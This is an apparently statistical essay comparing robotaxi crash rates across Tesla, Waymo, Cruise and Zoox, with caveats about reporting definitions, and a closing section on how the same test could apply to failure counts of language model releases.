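On 22 January 2026, Tesla began removing the employees who rode in its robotaxis as safety monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and appeared in 24 federal crash reports. That is about 12 crashes per million miles.

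Both companies' exposures are therefore public, but a fair test also needs Waymo's count under the same reporting rule. The closest count comes from the IIHS study, which reports 372 driverless incidents in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. If the two fleets had equal rates, Tesla would be expected to have about 15 of the 396 combined incidents, and the chance of it having 24 or more would be 2.1%.

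This p-value is unreliable because the counts differ in two ways that bias the comparison in opposite directions. Waymo's 372 incidents date from the period when companies had to report any contact, so they include scrapes that Tesla would no longer need to report. But IIHS removed incidents on private property and other irrelevant cases from Waymo's count, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's. This filtering removed about a quarter of the incidents in the IIHS data. If it removed a quarter of Tesla's, 18 would remain and the p-value would rise to 25%.

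Injury crashes are more clearly defined but too rare for a useful comparison. Motorhead's tally includes one driverless Tesla crash that put someone in hospital. At Waymo's any-injury rate, we would expect 1.3 injury crashes in 2 million miles, so one crash is consistent with that rate. The test would need about 13 million driverless Tesla miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice Waymo's, a distance Tesla may reach soon.

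Tesla's record shows why failures need to be defined before they are counted. In July, the company told investors that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Motorhead's tally had six driverless crashes by the end of June, so both statements can be true only if none of the six was "notable". In three crashes since January, a remote operator was steering the car. Those crashes belong in a count for Tesla's taxi service but arguably not in one for its driving software.

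The driverless cars' crashes appear to have grown more slowly than their mileage, although Motorhead also writes that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that cumulative driverless mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter, which implies roughly 250,000 miles by the end of June. The cars therefore had 6 crashes in the first 250,000 miles and 18 in the next 1.75 million, a fall from 24 per million miles to about 10. With so few early crashes, the evidence for a real fall is weak (p = 7%).

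A comparison of Tesla's cars with and without monitors is also inconclusive. Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, when monitors were still on board. That rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, against 12 for the driverless cars, with a one-sided p-value of 17%. Monitors could prevent crashes, so the earlier count may understate how often the software alone would have failed.

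Less careful comparisons circulate widely. Electrek compared 4 Tesla crashes in 250,000 miles with 1,267 Waymo crashes in 125 million miles and concluded that Tesla crashed more often. The Waymo count came from all federal reports involving its vehicles, but the mileage covered only driverless trips. Even if the figures were comparable, a Tesla fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have 4 or more crashes in 250,000 miles 25% of the time.

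Tesla's newest model, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and that the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. We cannot calculate a crash rate from these counts without separate mileage for the Cybercab, and some of the crashes may already be among the 24.

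### Cruise and Zoox

Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but had no mileage for Cruise. We can't calculate its crash rate, its ratio to Waymo's or a p-value from that count alone. We can calculate only that Cruise would have needed about 32 million driverless miles for its rate to equal Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles. Anyone with a credible upper limit on Cruise's mileage could calculate a lower limit on its crash rate and compare that with Waymo's.

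Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes, including those during supervised driving, and its mileage is also missing. In the study, side-impact crashes made up 29% of Cruise's driverless total and 17% of Waymo's. These shares can't replace crash rates, because a company can have a high share of one crash type by having few of the others.

### Language models

As of early December 2026, no major developer of language models seems to have published both failure counts in real use and the amount of use for two releases, so the test can't be run on language models from public data. In its 2025 account of degraded answers, for example, Anthropic gave the share of requests that a bug affected, but not failure counts for two releases under one definition.

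Besides those counts and exposures, an outsider would need to know how the developer found the failures, how many shared a cause, and whether the two releases handled similar work. Error rates on a fixed set of test prompts come with an exposure, but they measure performance on those prompts, not in deployment.

A widely used chatbot probably has enough traffic for this test. Suppose one release fails seriously once in a million conversations and another fails twice as often. With equal traffic, detecting the difference takes about 54 failures across both releases, or 18 million conversations with each. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could collect that many in a few hours. Finding the 54 failures among 36 million conversations would be much harder, especially if they were wrong answers that users had no reason to question.
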